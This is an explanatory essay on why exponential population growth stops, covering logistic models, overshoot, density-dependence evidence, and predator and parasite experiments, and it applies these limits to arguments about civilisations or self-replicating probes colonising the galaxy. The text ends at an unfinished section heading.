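# Does exponential growth in living systems always stop, and would the same limits apply to a civilisation expanding through space?

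## What exactly is being claimed?

Exponential growth is growth by a constant proportion in each unit of time. Bacteria, rabbits and people all multiply this way when food and room are plentiful, but in every population that biologists have followed for long enough, growth has slowed, stopped or given way to a crash. Some writers on extraterrestrial life think this record matters for space too. Chyba and Hand (2005), in *Astrobiology*, a review of the science of life in the universe, remark that scenarios of galactic colonisation show "a faith in exponential reproduction" and neglect ecological factors such as predation. If this criticism is fair, what ecologists know about populations in ponds and flasks is a reason to doubt that anyone could fill a galaxy. Whether it is fair depends on what "growth always stops" means.

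### How populations grow

Let r be the growth rate: births minus deaths per individual per unit of time. If r stays constant, a population that starts with N₀ members will after a time t have

N(t) = N₀·e^(rt)

members, where e is about 2.718. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or roughly 0.69 / r, and it does not depend on the size of the population. Going from ten to twenty takes as long as going from ten billion to twenty billion.

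The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can divide about twice an hour in ideal conditions, which makes r about 1.39 per hour. One cell weighs roughly a trillionth of a gram. If growth continued unbroken, a single cell would double 48 times in a day and produce about 280 grams of bacteria, which is possible. After two days the mass would be about 80 billion tonnes. The colony would outweigh the Earth after about 66 hours and the entire Milky Way before the end of the fourth day.

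Species that breed slowly reach the same result later. Malthus wrote in *Essay on Population* in 1798 that the germs of life in one spot of earth, given ample food and room, "would fill millions of worlds" in a few thousand years. In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin held that this rule had no exception, and used humans, whose numbers he said could double every 25 years, as his example of a slow breeder. The early editions said humans would run out of standing room in a few thousand years. By 1872 he had changed this to less than a thousand, as the comparison of editions at Darwin Online shows. The later figure is right, because a thousand years is enough for forty doublings, which multiply a population by about a trillion.

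In real populations the growth rate usually falls as crowding increases. Ecologists call this density dependence, and the simplest equation for it is the logistic:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The left-hand side is the number of individuals the population gains per unit of time, and r is the growth rate of an uncrowded population. K is the carrying capacity, the population size at which births and deaths balance in a given environment. The term in brackets reduces the growth rate as the environment fills. At 1% of K the population grows at 99% of its uncrowded rate, at half of K it grows at half that rate, and at K it stops growing. Above K the term is negative and the population shrinks. According to Bacaër (2011), *Verhulst and the logistic equation (1838)*, the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced the equation in 1838, using data from Belgium and other countries, and later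 researchers rediscovered it only in the 1920s.

Suppose that a litre of broth can support a trillion bacteria. The descendants of a single cell take between sixteen and seventeen hours to reach 1% of that number, then less than seven more hours to reach 99%. Someone who stopped counting after sixteen hours would have a record that fits pure exponential growth almost perfectly, and could not work out K from it. A long run of exponential growth is therefore poor evidence of how close a population is to K.

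Ecologists know that the logistic curve is an idealisation. In *Modeling Risk of Extreme Events in Generalized Verhulst Models*, Brilhante, Gomes and Pestana quote Smith's 1963 remark that the curve's wide acceptance probably owes most to its mathematical simplicity and biological clarity. According to Smith, ecologists generally agreed on the more modest point that growth rates decline with density. Some populations overshoot K, the level that resources can sustain, and then decline, which a logistic population starting below K never does.

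### Three claims of different strength

The weak claim is that no exponential growth lasts forever. The argument is arithmetic and needs no biology. It holds even if the universe is infinite, because nothing travels faster than light. After a time t, all the descendants of one ancestor must lie within a sphere of radius ct, where c is the speed of light, and the volume of that sphere grows only as the cube of t. Exponential growth eventually exceeds cubic growth, so the density of descendants would have to increase without limit.

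The same arithmetic applies to machines. A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) recounts an objection by the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman that if the number of such probes grew exponentially, the descendants of a single one would turn the whole mass of the galaxy into probes within 2 million years. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes the same outcome as taking about 150 generations. This is a good argument against endless growth, but a much weaker argument that probes would fail to reach every star, which takes far less growth. One probe for each of the galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars means 37 doublings from a single ancestor. The bacteria in the litre of broth pass 100 billion in a little over eighteen hours. Unlike bacteria, probes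 would have to cross light years to find more material, but that difficulty comes from distance and engineering rather than from the amount of growth required.

The middle claim is that resources, enemies or behaviour end exponential growth. Malthus had already named all three: lack of room and food, predation, and, among humans, the foresight that leads people to delay marriage. This claim is about causes, and it could be wrong in a particular case. For example, a run of hard winters can halt the growth of a population that has plenty of food and few enemies, regardless of its density. Only ecological evidence can show how often and how strongly each cause operates. Even if a species has a carrying capacity wherever it lives, we can't infer from this how large that capacity is or how many places the species can reach.

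The strong claim is that growth ends well before one system fills all that it could reach. Of the three claims, only this one is a reason to doubt that a civilisation could expand across space. The other two could both be true of a full galaxy, where every planetary system already holds as many inhabitants as its matter and starlight can support. Exponential growth has ended there, as the weak claim requires, and scarce resources have ended it, as the middle claim requires.

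The physicist Frank Tipler, perhaps the firmest believer in galactic expansion, holds this combination of views. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler writes that once an intelligent species starts to spread between the stars, only the speed of light limits it. He also argues that such a species would consume all the matter in its domain like "a horde of locusts", and that where intelligent life is common it will use up its resources and die out. These claims are consistent, even if one finds the picture unappealing or far-fetched. Populations that regularly stopped expanding while most of the accessible ground was still empty would be evidence against it, but more examples of populations that ran out of food would not.

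Whether the strong claim holds depends largely on what counts as "accessible". A lizard that occupies the whole of one island and none of the next has stopped early only if it could have crossed the water. Otherwise, it has filled all the space accessible to it. The biological record supports the strong claim only to the extent that it shows species stopping short of places they could both reach and live in.

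### Numbers and territory

A population can stop growing in one place while still spreading to others. Ecologists call this spread range expansion, and its moving edge the front. When a forest spreads across abandoned farmland, for example, the trees in its interior may only replace themselves while seedlings keep extending its edge.

The best-known calculation about settling the galaxy concerns territory. Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, supposed that humanity sends expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light years, and that the colonies later send out their own. If there were no pauses between voyages, the frontier would be roughly a sphere whose radius grows at a tenth of the speed of light, and settlers would cross most of the galaxy within 650,000 years. If each colony waited about the length of a voyage before launching the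 next one, this would take roughly twice as long.

This calculation doesn't use a birth rate. The number of stars inside an expanding sphere grows with the cube of time, not exponentially, and it grows more slowly still once the sphere is wider than the galaxy's disc is thick. A thousand years after departure, the number of settled stars takes about 260 years to double; after five thousand years, it takes about 1,300. Every colony could level off at its own carrying capacity without slowing the expansion, provided it sent out a few ships at some point. So the charge of "faith in exponential reproduction" doesn't apply to Hart's version of the argument, or at least not directly.

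An ecological limit on growth could still slow expansion through space, because the speed of a front can depend on the growth rate at its edge. Chyba and Hand suggest that probes which evolved to prey on one another would multiply more slowly and hence spread more slowly. But the galaxy is about 10 billion years old, more than 7,000 times Hart's slower estimate of 1.3 million years for crossing it. Even a thousandfold slowdown would let settlers cross the galaxy in 1.3 billion years. To explain an empty galaxy, an ecological limit would have to slow the front several thousandfold, stop it outright, or prevent it from ever setting out.

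### The Hart–Tipler argument

Hart starts from what he calls Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He reasoned that if another civilisation had arisen in the galaxy and begun to expand, it would have needed a few million years at most to get here, and it has had billions, so no such civilisation exists. In 1980 Tipler replaced the colonists with self-replicating probes. Each probe arrives at a star, makes several copies of itself out of asteroid material and sends them on to further stars. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes him as saying that this happens "with no further expense to the original species" once the first few probes are built. He estimated then that the probes would spread through the galaxy in less than 300 million years with the rockets of the day. He later reduced this to 100 million years, or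 a few million for probes that travel at a tenth of the speed of light. Even the longest of these times is only 3% of the galaxy's age. One expanding civilisation would be enough to reach Earth, however many others stay at home. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) traces this point to a 1983 paper by David Brin.

The conflict between the short time that settlement needs and the absence of any sign of settlers is called the Fermi paradox. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, objects to both words. The physicist Enrico Fermi did ask "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, but Herbert York, who was at the table, remembered him concluding that interstellar flight might be impossible or not worth the effort, or that civilisations might not last long enough to manage it. Hart was the one who argued from the absence of extraterrestrials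 that none exist. That argument rests on unproven assumptions, of which Gray lists four: that interstellar travel is feasible, that settlers would fill the galaxy quickly, that the Earth would be among the places they took, and that the settled state would then persist for many millions or billions of years. A limit on growth could make more than one of these assumptions false. The last is easy to overlook. A civilisation that filled the galaxy, overshot its resources and collapsed a billion years ago would have been a counterexample to the strong claim, yet we would still see no sign of it.

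Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends the argument from one galaxy to the whole universe. He supposes that galaxies now and then give rise to a self-spreading technology, whose front moves outward at a constant speed and makes every galaxy it reaches uninhabitable for observers like us. If X is the expected number of launches that could have affected a given galaxy by now, the fraction of galaxies already taken over is 1 − e^(−X), and half of them have gone when X equals ln 2. In a universe that did not expand, and with launches inside the galaxy itself left out, the formula for X would be

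X = (π/3)·n·λ·u³·T⁴

where n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, λ the rate of launches per galaxy, u the speed of the front and T the time since launches became possible. Time enters as a fourth power, so here too the result owes nothing to exponential growth in the number of probes. With cosmic expansion included, and launches possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, fronts that move at a tenth of the speed of light would have taken half the universe by today if about one galaxy in a million had ever produced one. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion is enough, because ten times the speed gives a thousand times the volume. These figures measure how rare a launch must be if nothing ever stops a front. That nothing does is a premise of the model, and it is the premise that the strong claim denies.

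## How do resource limits stop a population?

A population levels off when births no longer exceed deaths, and a food shortage affects both. Underfed females mature later, bear fewer young and lose more of them. Underfed animals of any age are more likely to die of cold, infection or starvation. Each additional animal takes a share of a limited supply, so both effects grow with crowding. Shelter can also run short. Damselfish hide from predators in branching corals. Colorado State University's *Lecture 6 Evidence for density dependence* (2017) cites a finding by Holbrook and Schmitt that predators kill more damselfish when others already fill the hiding places.

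Suppose that in an empty environment there are 0.6 births and 0.2 deaths per animal per year, and that each animal added to the population lowers the birth rate and raises the death rate by 0.002. With N animals, the birth rate is 0.6 − 0.002N and the death rate is 0.2 + 0.002N. The two are equal when N is 100, which is the carrying capacity, K. This is the logistic equation with r equal to 0.4. At K, 40 animals are still born each year, but 40 also die. If the food supply doubles, so that each added animal changes the two rates by only 0.001, K rises to 200. K also depends on conditions other than food. If the climate turns colder and kills an extra tenth of the animals every year, however crowded they are, K falls from 100 to 75.

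The straight lines in this example are a simplification. For example, *Growth-density inversion in Escherichia coli reveals superlinear, not sublinear, density dependence* reports that the effect of crowding on *E. coli* increases more than proportionally with density.

### The scarcest necessity

Most organisms need many things at once. According to Liebig's law of the minimum, named after the nineteenth-century German chemist Justus von Liebig, the limit comes from whichever necessity is scarcest relative to need. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the supplies of each resource, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the amounts that one individual requires, then

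K = the smallest of R₁/q₁, R₂/q₂, ...

Marine plankton contain roughly 16 atoms of nitrogen for every atom of phosphorus. If water holds 1,600 units of nitrogen and 50 of phosphorus, the nitrogen is enough for 100 units of plankton but the phosphorus is enough for only 50, so K is 50. Adding nitrogen doesn't raise K. Doubling the phosphorus doubles it, but any phosphorus beyond that has no effect, because nitrogen is then the limit. Removing one limit raises K only as far as the next one. The law works best for resources that have no substitute, such as phosphorus. An animal that can switch between foods is less limited by a shortage of one of them.

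The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann applied similar reasoning to life as a whole. He held that living things compete for the usable energy that reaches the Earth from the Sun, rather than for raw materials, which are abundant in air, water and soil. The Russian biologist Georgy Gause quotes him in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), calls such a limiting factor a "narrow link", and describes experiments designed to isolate one at a time.

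### Food and waste in the laboratory

*Paramecium* is a single-celled pond organism that eats bacteria. Gause put twenty of them in 5 cubic centimetres of salt solution with a fixed dose of bacteria, which could not multiply there. Every day for 25 days he counted a sample, then kept the paramecia but replaced the old liquid with a fresh dose of food. Every other day he also rinsed the animals to stop their waste from building up. The population followed an S-shaped curve and then fluctuated around a steady level. By then the paramecia were eating all the bacteria they received, and the cloudy liquid turned clear between feeds.

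To test whether food set this level, Gause improved the solution and compared two concentrations of bacteria, one twice the other. He measured each population by its total volume, with one *Paramecium caudatum* as the unit. On the richer diet, the plateau of *P. caudatum* rose from 64 to 137, and that of its smaller relative *P. aurelia* rose from 105 to 195. Both increases are close to the doubling expected if food were the only limit. Vandermeer (1969) later grew four species of these single-celled animals separately and found that the logistic equation described all four quite well. In Gause's earlier tubes, to which he added no fresh food, *Paramecium* also levelled off, but the animals began to die soon afterwards because a lasting plateau needs a continuing supply of food.

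Yeast in a closed tube with little oxygen stops growing for a different reason. It turns sugar into alcohol, which poisons it. Gause compared brewer's yeast with a second species that makes about twice as much alcohol per unit of volume. The brewer's yeast stopped growing at 13.0 units of volume and the other species at 5.8. Multiplying each volume by the alcohol produced per unit gives nearly the same concentration for both, 1.47% and 1.43%. When Gause repeated the experiment a year later, both species grew much less, but the alcohol concentration at which they stopped was 1.53% for each. With more air, this threshold rose to about 2.0% and 1.8%, so it depends on conditions.

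Gause points out that alcohol stopped the yeast from growing before the energy in the tube ran out. This resembles the strong claim, that growth ends well before a system fills all it could reach. But the alcohol could not leave the tube, and a stream of fresh liquid would have carried it away. The environment's capacity to absorb waste can run short just as food can, and Liebig's law covers both. A waste product can also become a resource for other organisms, as oxygen did after early microbes began to release it.

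### Why some populations overshoot

A logistic population that starts below its carrying capacity, K, never overshoots it, because births and deaths respond immediately to population size. If the response is delayed, the population can overshoot. For example, suppose two populations each start with 100 animals, have a carrying capacity of 1,000 and grow by up to 50% a year. Growth depends on the current year's numbers in the first population and on the numbers two years earlier in the second, perhaps because those animals eat food that grew when there were fewer of them.

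| Year | Immediate response | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 289 | 305 |
| 6 | 636 | 818 |
| 9 | 910 | 1,369 |
| 12 | 987 | 950 |
| 15 | 998 | 743 |

The second population passes 1,000 in year seven. It still grows by a fifth the following year, because its births and deaths depend on the population in year five, which was 607 animals. It peaks in year nine, falls below K, and then settles after smaller and smaller swings.

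Slow growth can make the same delay harmless. If the animal population grew by at most 10% a year, a two-year delay would produce no overshoot. In the standard continuous version of the equation, the outcome depends on the product of the growth rate r and the delay τ. If the product is below about 0.37, the population approaches K smoothly. Between 0.37 and 1.57 it overshoots and then settles, and above 1.57 it cycles indefinitely. *Density-dependent recruitment but not survival drives cyclic dynamics* reports a delay of this kind in a wild field vole population whose numbers rise and fall in cycles. Survival around the peak and decline was lower when density one to two years earlier had been higher, although changes in recruitment, the arrival of new animals, contributed more to the cycles.

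In this example K stays fixed. A population that eats its food faster than the food regrows also lowers K, so its numbers may then fall much further.

### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

A famous case of overshoot comes from St Matthew Island, 332 square kilometres of tundra in the Bering Sea. In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 yearling reindeer there, 24 of them female, as a food reserve for a radio station's staff, who soon left. The island had no wolves and was thick with lichen, the reindeer's favourite winter food. The biologist David Klein surveyed the herd in 1957, 1963 and 1966, and described its history in a 1968 paper that Lee (2023) reprints in *Note to File*.

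Klein found about 1,350 reindeer in 1957. The Alaska Game Commission's *Caribou Management studies* (1958) put their average growth since 1944 at 34% a year and described their condition as excellent. By the summer of 1963 there were 6,000, so the herd had kept growing by about 28% a year. Three years later Klein counted 42 living reindeer among the skeletons. All but one were female, and the one male probably could not breed. The herd died out within a couple of decades of the crash.

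Klein blamed a combination of too many animals, ruined pasture and a severe winter. By 1963 the lichen mat on St Matthew's old winter pastures was seldom more than one centimetre deep, and what was left was shattered and loose. On neighbouring Hall Island, which the reindeer never reached, the mat was 8 to 12 centimetres deep. Adult females weighed 38% less than in 1957 and adult males 43% less. Klein also reported a fall from 75 to 60 fawns per 100 adult females. The leg bones of the dead contained no marrow fat, which pointed to starvation, and the size of the unborn fawns dated the deaths to late February and March. On St Paul and Nunivak, the two islands in the region with weather records, snow was deeper that winter than in any of the previous twenty years.

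Miller, Barry and Calvert, in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* (2005), argue that the weather alone was enough to cause the crash. They traced the figure of 75 fawns to a small sample that Klein had earlier rejected as biased. The better data give about 60 in both years, so there is no sign that breeding had slowed. They reason that a herd short of food would have dwindled over several years, as the St Paul herd did after 1938, rather than losing 99% of its members in one winter. They also cite evidence that snow and ice can starve an uncrowded herd. Caribou on Bathurst Island in the Canadian Arctic lost 83% of their number in the winter of 1996–97, from a density of only 0.03 per square kilometre, compared with about 18 on St Matthew.

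Klein argued that weather alone did not explain the die-off on St Matthew, because the herds on St Paul and Nunivak went through the same winter without a large die-off, though many animals did die on Nunivak. This is the best evidence that earlier hunger contributed to the deaths on St Matthew, but it is not conclusive. Nobody recorded the weather on St Matthew, and a crust of ice may have sealed the pasture there. Klein later reconstructed that winter with two climatologists, John Walsh and Martha Shulski. The Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* reports their conclusion that storms, deep snow and hard crusts kept the reindeer from food they had "already depleted".

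The corrected fawn counts still fit overshoot, because a herd that keeps breeding at nearly full speed after destroying its main winter food is behaving much like the delayed population in the table. At the reindeer's growth rate, a delay of a year and a half would be enough for overshoot. The lichen had certainly not kept pace with the herd. Klein and Shulski (2009), in *Lichen Recovery Following Heavy Grazing by Reindeer Delayed by Climate Warming*, found that 41 years after the die-off it had regrown to only 12% of the level on Hall Island, partly because the climate had become warmer and drier. Miller and colleagues also expected the herd to run short of food eventually. The case for overshoot is strong, but the speed and depth of the crash were probably due in large part to one winter.

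### How general is this?

Ecologists have argued since the 1930s over whether crowding or weather controls most populations. The entomologist Alexander Nicholson held that crowding commonly limits growth, an effect called density dependence, and that without it nothing could keep a population within bounds. In 1954 Andrewartha and Birch countered with the example of thrips, tiny insects whose changes in number they could largely explain by the weather. Johnson (2024), in *Weak signals, strong debates*, recalls that the dispute peaked at a 1957 symposium, where biologists argued with what one of them called "almost religious fervor".

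Mathematicians have since settled part of the argument in Nicholson's favour. If growth varies with the weather but never with density, the effects of good and bad years accumulate. With nothing to return it to a usual level, the population drifts further from its starting size. Weather can change K, as the colder climate did in the example with 100 animals, but only density dependence can keep a population near K.

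Ziebarth and colleagues (2010), cited by Johnson, found that even the thrips are evidence for density dependence. Strong density dependence quickly removes the effects of past years on a population's size, so this year's weather explains much of this year's number. If density dependence is weak, the effects of many years' weather accumulate, and the latest year explains little.

In *Strength of evidence for density dependence in abundance time series*, Brook and Bradshaw (2006) collected yearly counts for 1,198 species (639 invertebrates, 529 vertebrates and 30 plants), with an average of 22 year-to-year changes each. They fitted five models to every series, three of them with density dependence, and divided support among the five according to how well each fitted, with a penalty for complexity. The density-dependent models received 74.7% of the support. Later papers sometimes misquote this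 figure as the share of species that show density dependence. The share of species varied with the method. A density-dependent model ranked best in 66% to 94% of species, while traditional significance tests, which assume density independence unless the data rule it out, detected density dependence in only 33% to 50%.

The results for single species show why such tests can miss density dependence. The desert locust data gave it 99.7% support, but the whooping crane data gave it only 36%. A species recovering from near extinction, like the crane, may be so far below K that its growth looks exponential, whatever limits it will meet later. Longer series gave density dependence more support. In every species followed for about 90 generations or more, average growth was close to zero, but that would be true of almost any population that survived so long, since growth of just 5% per generation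 would have multiplied it about eightyfold.

Counting errors can bias the result in the other direction, towards density dependence. If a population stays at 100 but observers count 100, 120 and 100, the counts rise and then fall from a high density, which looks like density dependence even though the population never changed. Knape and de Valpine (2012) allowed for such errors and, as Johnson reports, concluded that they can create an illusion of strong density dependence. Brook and Bradshaw had already tested for this by comparing 83 vertebrate species with precise direct counts against 446 with rougher indices. If errors were producing the result, support for density dependence should have been higher in the rougher data, but it was 71%, compared with 87% in the precise data. This is reassuring, but the two groups contain different species, and one of the significance tests showed no difference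 between them.

Thibaut and Connolly (2019), in *Hierarchical modeling strengthens evidence for density-dependence in observational time series*, allowed for counting error and found very little evidence of density dependence when they tested populations one at a time. When they analysed all the populations together, the evidence was very strong, although the estimated effects were weaker. Density dependence was stronger in insects and fish than in birds and mammals. The Osenberg Lab's *Density-dependent mortality in fishes (finally!)* describes a synthesis which found that the strength of density dependence can vary several hundredfold or more even within one species of fish, and that crowding sometimes lowers mortality.

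*Weak evidence of density dependent population regulation* (Gebreyohannes and Houlahan, 2024) reports the most sceptical recent result. It tested which models best forecast a population one year ahead, using more than 16,000 population series, about four fifths of them from North American bird surveys. Neither of two simple density-dependent models did significantly better than both of the models without density dependence in any of the 14 datasets.

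Johnson's estimates suggest why accounting for density dependence improves forecasts so little. From 1,020 series, each spanning at least 25 years, he calculated that a population takes on average about three years to return halfway to its usual level after a disturbance. A population 20% above that level should still be about 16% above it a year later. That change of four percentage points is smaller than typical counting errors, which Johnson puts at 10% to 20%, so ignoring density dependence would make a forecast only slightly worse. The strength of density dependence also varies widely between populations and tends to be weaker in large-bodied species.

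These estimates describe the pull over a single year. Johnson assumes that every population returns to some long-run level, and asks how strongly it is held there. The answer depended on which of several reasonable models he fitted, with the share of populations under only weak long-term control ranging from about 12% to 50%.

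## How far do predators and disease hold populations down?

Long series of counts can show that something pulls a population back towards a usual level, but not what it is. Hunger may be the cause, but predators, parasites and infections can have the same effect if they kill a larger share of a population as it becomes more crowded. They may also keep it well below the number its food could support. To tell these causes apart, ecologists remove the enemies or add food and see how the population changes.

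### The Lotka–Volterra model

The simplest mathematical account of predators and prey dates from the 1920s, when Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra arrived at it independently. VBD Hub's *Predator–prey dynamics* describes the model and its later refinements. If N is the number of prey and P the number of predators,

dN/dt = rN − aNP

dP/dt = bNP − qP

The term rN is the exponential growth of the prey, which never run short of food in this version. Predators kill prey at the rate aNP, which is proportional to both populations because predators and prey meet more often when there are more of either. Predators are born at the rate bNP, where b reflects how well they turn prey into young, and die at the rate qP.

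Both populations hold steady when the right-hand sides are zero. Dividing the first by N gives r = aP, and dividing the second by P gives bN = q. The equilibrium is therefore

N* = q/b and P* = r/a

For example, let r be 0.5 per year, a 0.01, b 0.0004 and q 0.4. The equilibrium is 1,000 prey and 50 predators. Each predator kills ten prey a year, and every 25 kills produce one young predator. The prey's growth rate, r, affects only the number of predators at equilibrium, so doubling it would give 100 predators and still 1,000 prey.

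The two populations cycle if they start away from this equilibrium. When there are more than 1,000 prey, predators have more births than deaths. Once there are more than 50 predators, they kill prey faster than the prey breed, so the prey decline. The predators keep increasing until the prey fall to 1,000, and by then there are too many predators for the prey to stop declining. The predators then starve, and the prey recover only when fewer than 50 predators are left. As in other cases of overshoot, the cause is a delay, because the number of predators depends on how many prey there were some time ago. Small cycles last 2π/√(rq) years, or about 14 years in this example.

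Volterra wanted to explain why predatory fish made up a larger share of the Adriatic catch during the First World War, when there was much less fishing. If fishing removes predators and prey at a rate f, the equilibrium becomes (q + f)/b prey and (r − f)/a predators. With f at 0.1, the example has 1,250 prey and 40 predators. When fishing stops, the equilibrium shifts to more predators and fewer prey.

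Nothing in the original equations brings the populations back to equilibrium, so a hard winter that killed half the prey would put them on a different cycle for good. A carrying capacity for the prey changes this. If K is the number of prey that could live there without predators, the first equation becomes

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − aNP

Crowding now slows the prey's growth more when they are above equilibrium and less when they are below it, so the swings die away. With K at 4,000, each swing near equilibrium is a little over a third as large as the one before. The prey's equilibrium is still q/b, or 1,000, so predators hold them at a quarter of what their food would allow. Doubling the food doubles K, but at equilibrium it adds only about six predators and no prey. In Gause's *Paramecium*, which had no predators, doubling the food roughly doubled the population. If K were below 1,000, the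 predators would die out for lack of food and the prey would rise to K.

Real predators also need time to catch and eat their prey. Once prey are plentiful, a predator can't kill many more of them, so each prey animal's risk falls as their numbers grow. This works against the damping, and if K is large enough the cycles never die away. Ecologists call this the paradox of enrichment, because a richer environment can produce wider swings and a greater risk of extinction. In VBD Hub's worked example, multiplying K by 2.5 turns a steady balance into a permanent cycle.

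### Hares in the Yukon

Snowshoe hare numbers in Canada and Alaska rise and fall about every ten years, and the numbers of the lynx that eat them follow a year or two behind. Predation could drive this cycle, but the hares could also produce it on their own by overgrazing slow-growing shrubs.

In *Impact of Food and Predation on the Snowshoe Hare Cycle*, Krebs, Boutin and colleagues (1995) tested how food and predators affected hare numbers over eight years, using areas of one square kilometre near Kluane Lake in the Yukon. They supplied some areas with rabbit feed, put an electric fence around another to keep out lynx, coyotes and other predatory mammals, and gave one more both food and a fence. Hares could pass through the fences, and hawks and owls could fly over them. During the peak and decline of the cycle, the fence doubled the density of hares, food tripled it, and the two together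 increased it 11-fold. If the separate effects had multiplied, the increase would have been sixfold. Fertiliser on two other areas made the plants grow faster but did not increase the number of hares.

Extra food did not prevent the crash. Hares on the areas with food alone declined with the rest, as they had in an earlier trial when the team felled spruce and aspen for them to eat. Only the area with both food and a fence still had hares at the normal peak density well after the other populations had crashed. Krebs, Boonstra and Boutin (2018), in *Using experimentation to understand the 10-year snowshoe hare cycle*, report that predators killed about 95% of the hares and that almost none starved. They conclude that predation drives the cycle and even causes the fall in births. Hares under heavy predation have high levels of stress hormones and bear fewer young, and a comparison of eight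 mothers with their litters suggests that the young inherit the stress. Food has a larger role in a mathematical model by King and Schaffer, in which a shortage stops the increase and predators then cause the crash.

The exact size of these effects is uncertain. The team had only one area with a fence alone and one with both a fence and added food, so unknown differences between sites may have contributed. Most of the extra hares on the fed areas had moved in from the surrounding forest, so feeding the whole forest might not have tripled their number. Many hares also wandered out of the fenced areas and met predators outside, which would have made the treatments look weaker than they were. The evidence about the crash is stronger, since researchers in both the Yukon and Alberta found that predators caused almost all the hare deaths.

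It is harder to explain why food made so much difference inside a fence. Krebs and colleagues call this a puzzle, because they found no shortage of winter food on untreated areas. Perhaps food becomes the limit only when there are fewer predators, much as relieving one shortage makes the next one the limit under Liebig's law.

### Islands without predators

A hydroelectric dam in Venezuela created a more drastic test. Its reservoir, Lago Guri, turned forested hilltops into islands, and the smallest islands lost all the predators that eat vertebrates. In *Ecological meltdown in predator-free forest fragments*, Terborgh and colleagues (2001) reported that rodents, howler monkeys, iguanas and leaf-cutter ants were 10 to 100 times as dense on islands of 0.25 to 0.9 hectares as on the nearby mainland. These islands also had far fewer seedlings and saplings of the forest's large trees, so the herbivores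 were destroying their own future food.

Confinement may account for part of the difference, since animals on a tiny island can't leave when it gets crowded. Krebs, Zimmerling and colleagues reported in *Cyclic dynamics of snowshoe hares on a small island in the Yukon* that hares on a five-square-kilometre island in Kluane Lake averaged only twice the density of mainland hares. Confinement alone therefore seems unlikely to produce a hundredfold increase, although a much larger island in a northern lake is an imperfect comparison.

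### Animals too large to eat

Predators have much less effect on large herbivores. The Serengeti, a savannah in Tanzania and Kenya, has 28 species of hoofed and other large plant-eaters and ten species of large carnivores. Ecologists used 40 years of records to estimate the share of adult deaths caused by predators. It was 100% of recorded deaths for impala and oribi, a small antelope, but 23% for buffalo, about 5% for giraffe and close to zero for elephants. The share drops steeply above a body weight of about 150 kilograms. Lions, leopards, hyenas, jackals, eagles and pythons all hunt oribi, but only lions threaten adult buffalo and giraffe.

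Even if predators cause every death, they may not be limiting the population, because their victims might otherwise have starved. Between 1980 and 1987, poachers killed or poisoned most of the lions, hyenas and jackals in the northern Serengeti, unintentionally testing whether predators limited their prey. Oribi, Thomson's gazelle, warthog, impala and topi, all lighter than 150 kilograms, became much more common, then declined after the predators returned. Giraffe, which are much heavier, did not increase. In the neighbouring Mara Reserve, which kept its predators, none of the species that could be compared showed a similar rise (oribi don't live there).

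Giraffes were the only large species in this comparison, and they breed so slowly that eight years may have been too short for a clear response. Still, the result agrees with the records of deaths. The ecologists concluded that food limits the largest herbivores, which are too large for most predators to kill.

### Worms in grouse

Parasites can limit a population without killing many of its members. Red grouse on British moorland carry a gut worm that reduces the number of chicks a hen raises. Most grouse populations rise and crash every four to eight years. Hudson, Dobson and Newborn (1998), in *Prevention of Population Cycles by Parasite Removal*, tested whether the worm caused these cycles by treating wild birds for it just before the crashes they expected in 1989 and 1993.

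Researchers studied grouse populations on six moors in northern England. They caught roosting birds at night and gave them a drug against worms, treating four populations in 1989 and two of those again in 1993. They left the other two populations untreated as controls. In each treated population, they gave the drug to 1,000 to 3,000 birds, an estimated 15% to 50% of the breeding adults. Treatment made the population crashes smaller, though the effect was less clear on a moor where the gamekeeper had reached only about 15% of the birds. In the researchers' model, treating just over 20% was enough to prevent a crash. They concluded that the worms were necessary and sufficient to cause the population cycles.

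That conclusion may be too strong. The main measure was the number of grouse that hunters shot, and hunters tend to stop when there are fewer than 30 birds per square kilometre. A moderate decline can therefore look like a collapse in the records, which would exaggerate the difference between treated and untreated moors. Redpath, Mougeot and colleagues, including Hudson, reduced parasites on smaller areas of one square kilometre (*Testing the role of parasites in driving the cyclic population dynamics*, 2006). The birds raised larger broods, but the team found that other factors also contributed to the declines. Researchers have compared parasites with other possible causes, including climate, food and the birds' own behaviour (*Insights into population ecology from long-term studies of red grouse*, 2014).

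### Rabbits and myxomatosis

A deadly natural enemy can lose much of its effect as its victims evolve. European rabbits multiplied across Australia after settlers introduced them, with few of the enemies they had at home. In 1950 government scientists released the myxoma virus, which causes only mild disease in its natural hosts, wild rabbits of South America. In European rabbits it caused myxomatosis, which at first killed more than 99% of those infected. By common estimates, Australia's rabbit population fell from about 600 million to 100 million within two years.

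An outbreak this severe strongly favours any inherited resistance. Suppose one rabbit in a thousand has a 50% chance of surviving and the rest have a 1% chance. If every rabbit catches the disease and the young inherit resistance unchanged, resistant animals make up about 5% of the population after one outbreak and more than 70% after two. Real resistance depends on many genes and spreads more slowly, but it still spread within a few years. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected young rabbits from one district after successive outbreaks and infected them with the same strain of the virus each time, so any change in the death rate had to come from the rabbits. The strain killed about 90% of rabbits from populations that had never been exposed to the disease, but only about a quarter of those whose ancestors had lived through seven outbreaks.

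The virus changed too. Mosquitoes carry it from rabbit to rabbit, and a rabbit that dies within days gives them little time to pick it up. Somewhat milder strains soon replaced the original, although later ones evolved new ways to suppress the rabbits' immune systems. Rabbit numbers partly recovered, but myxomatosis still kept them below their former level.

### Why widespread species survive their enemies

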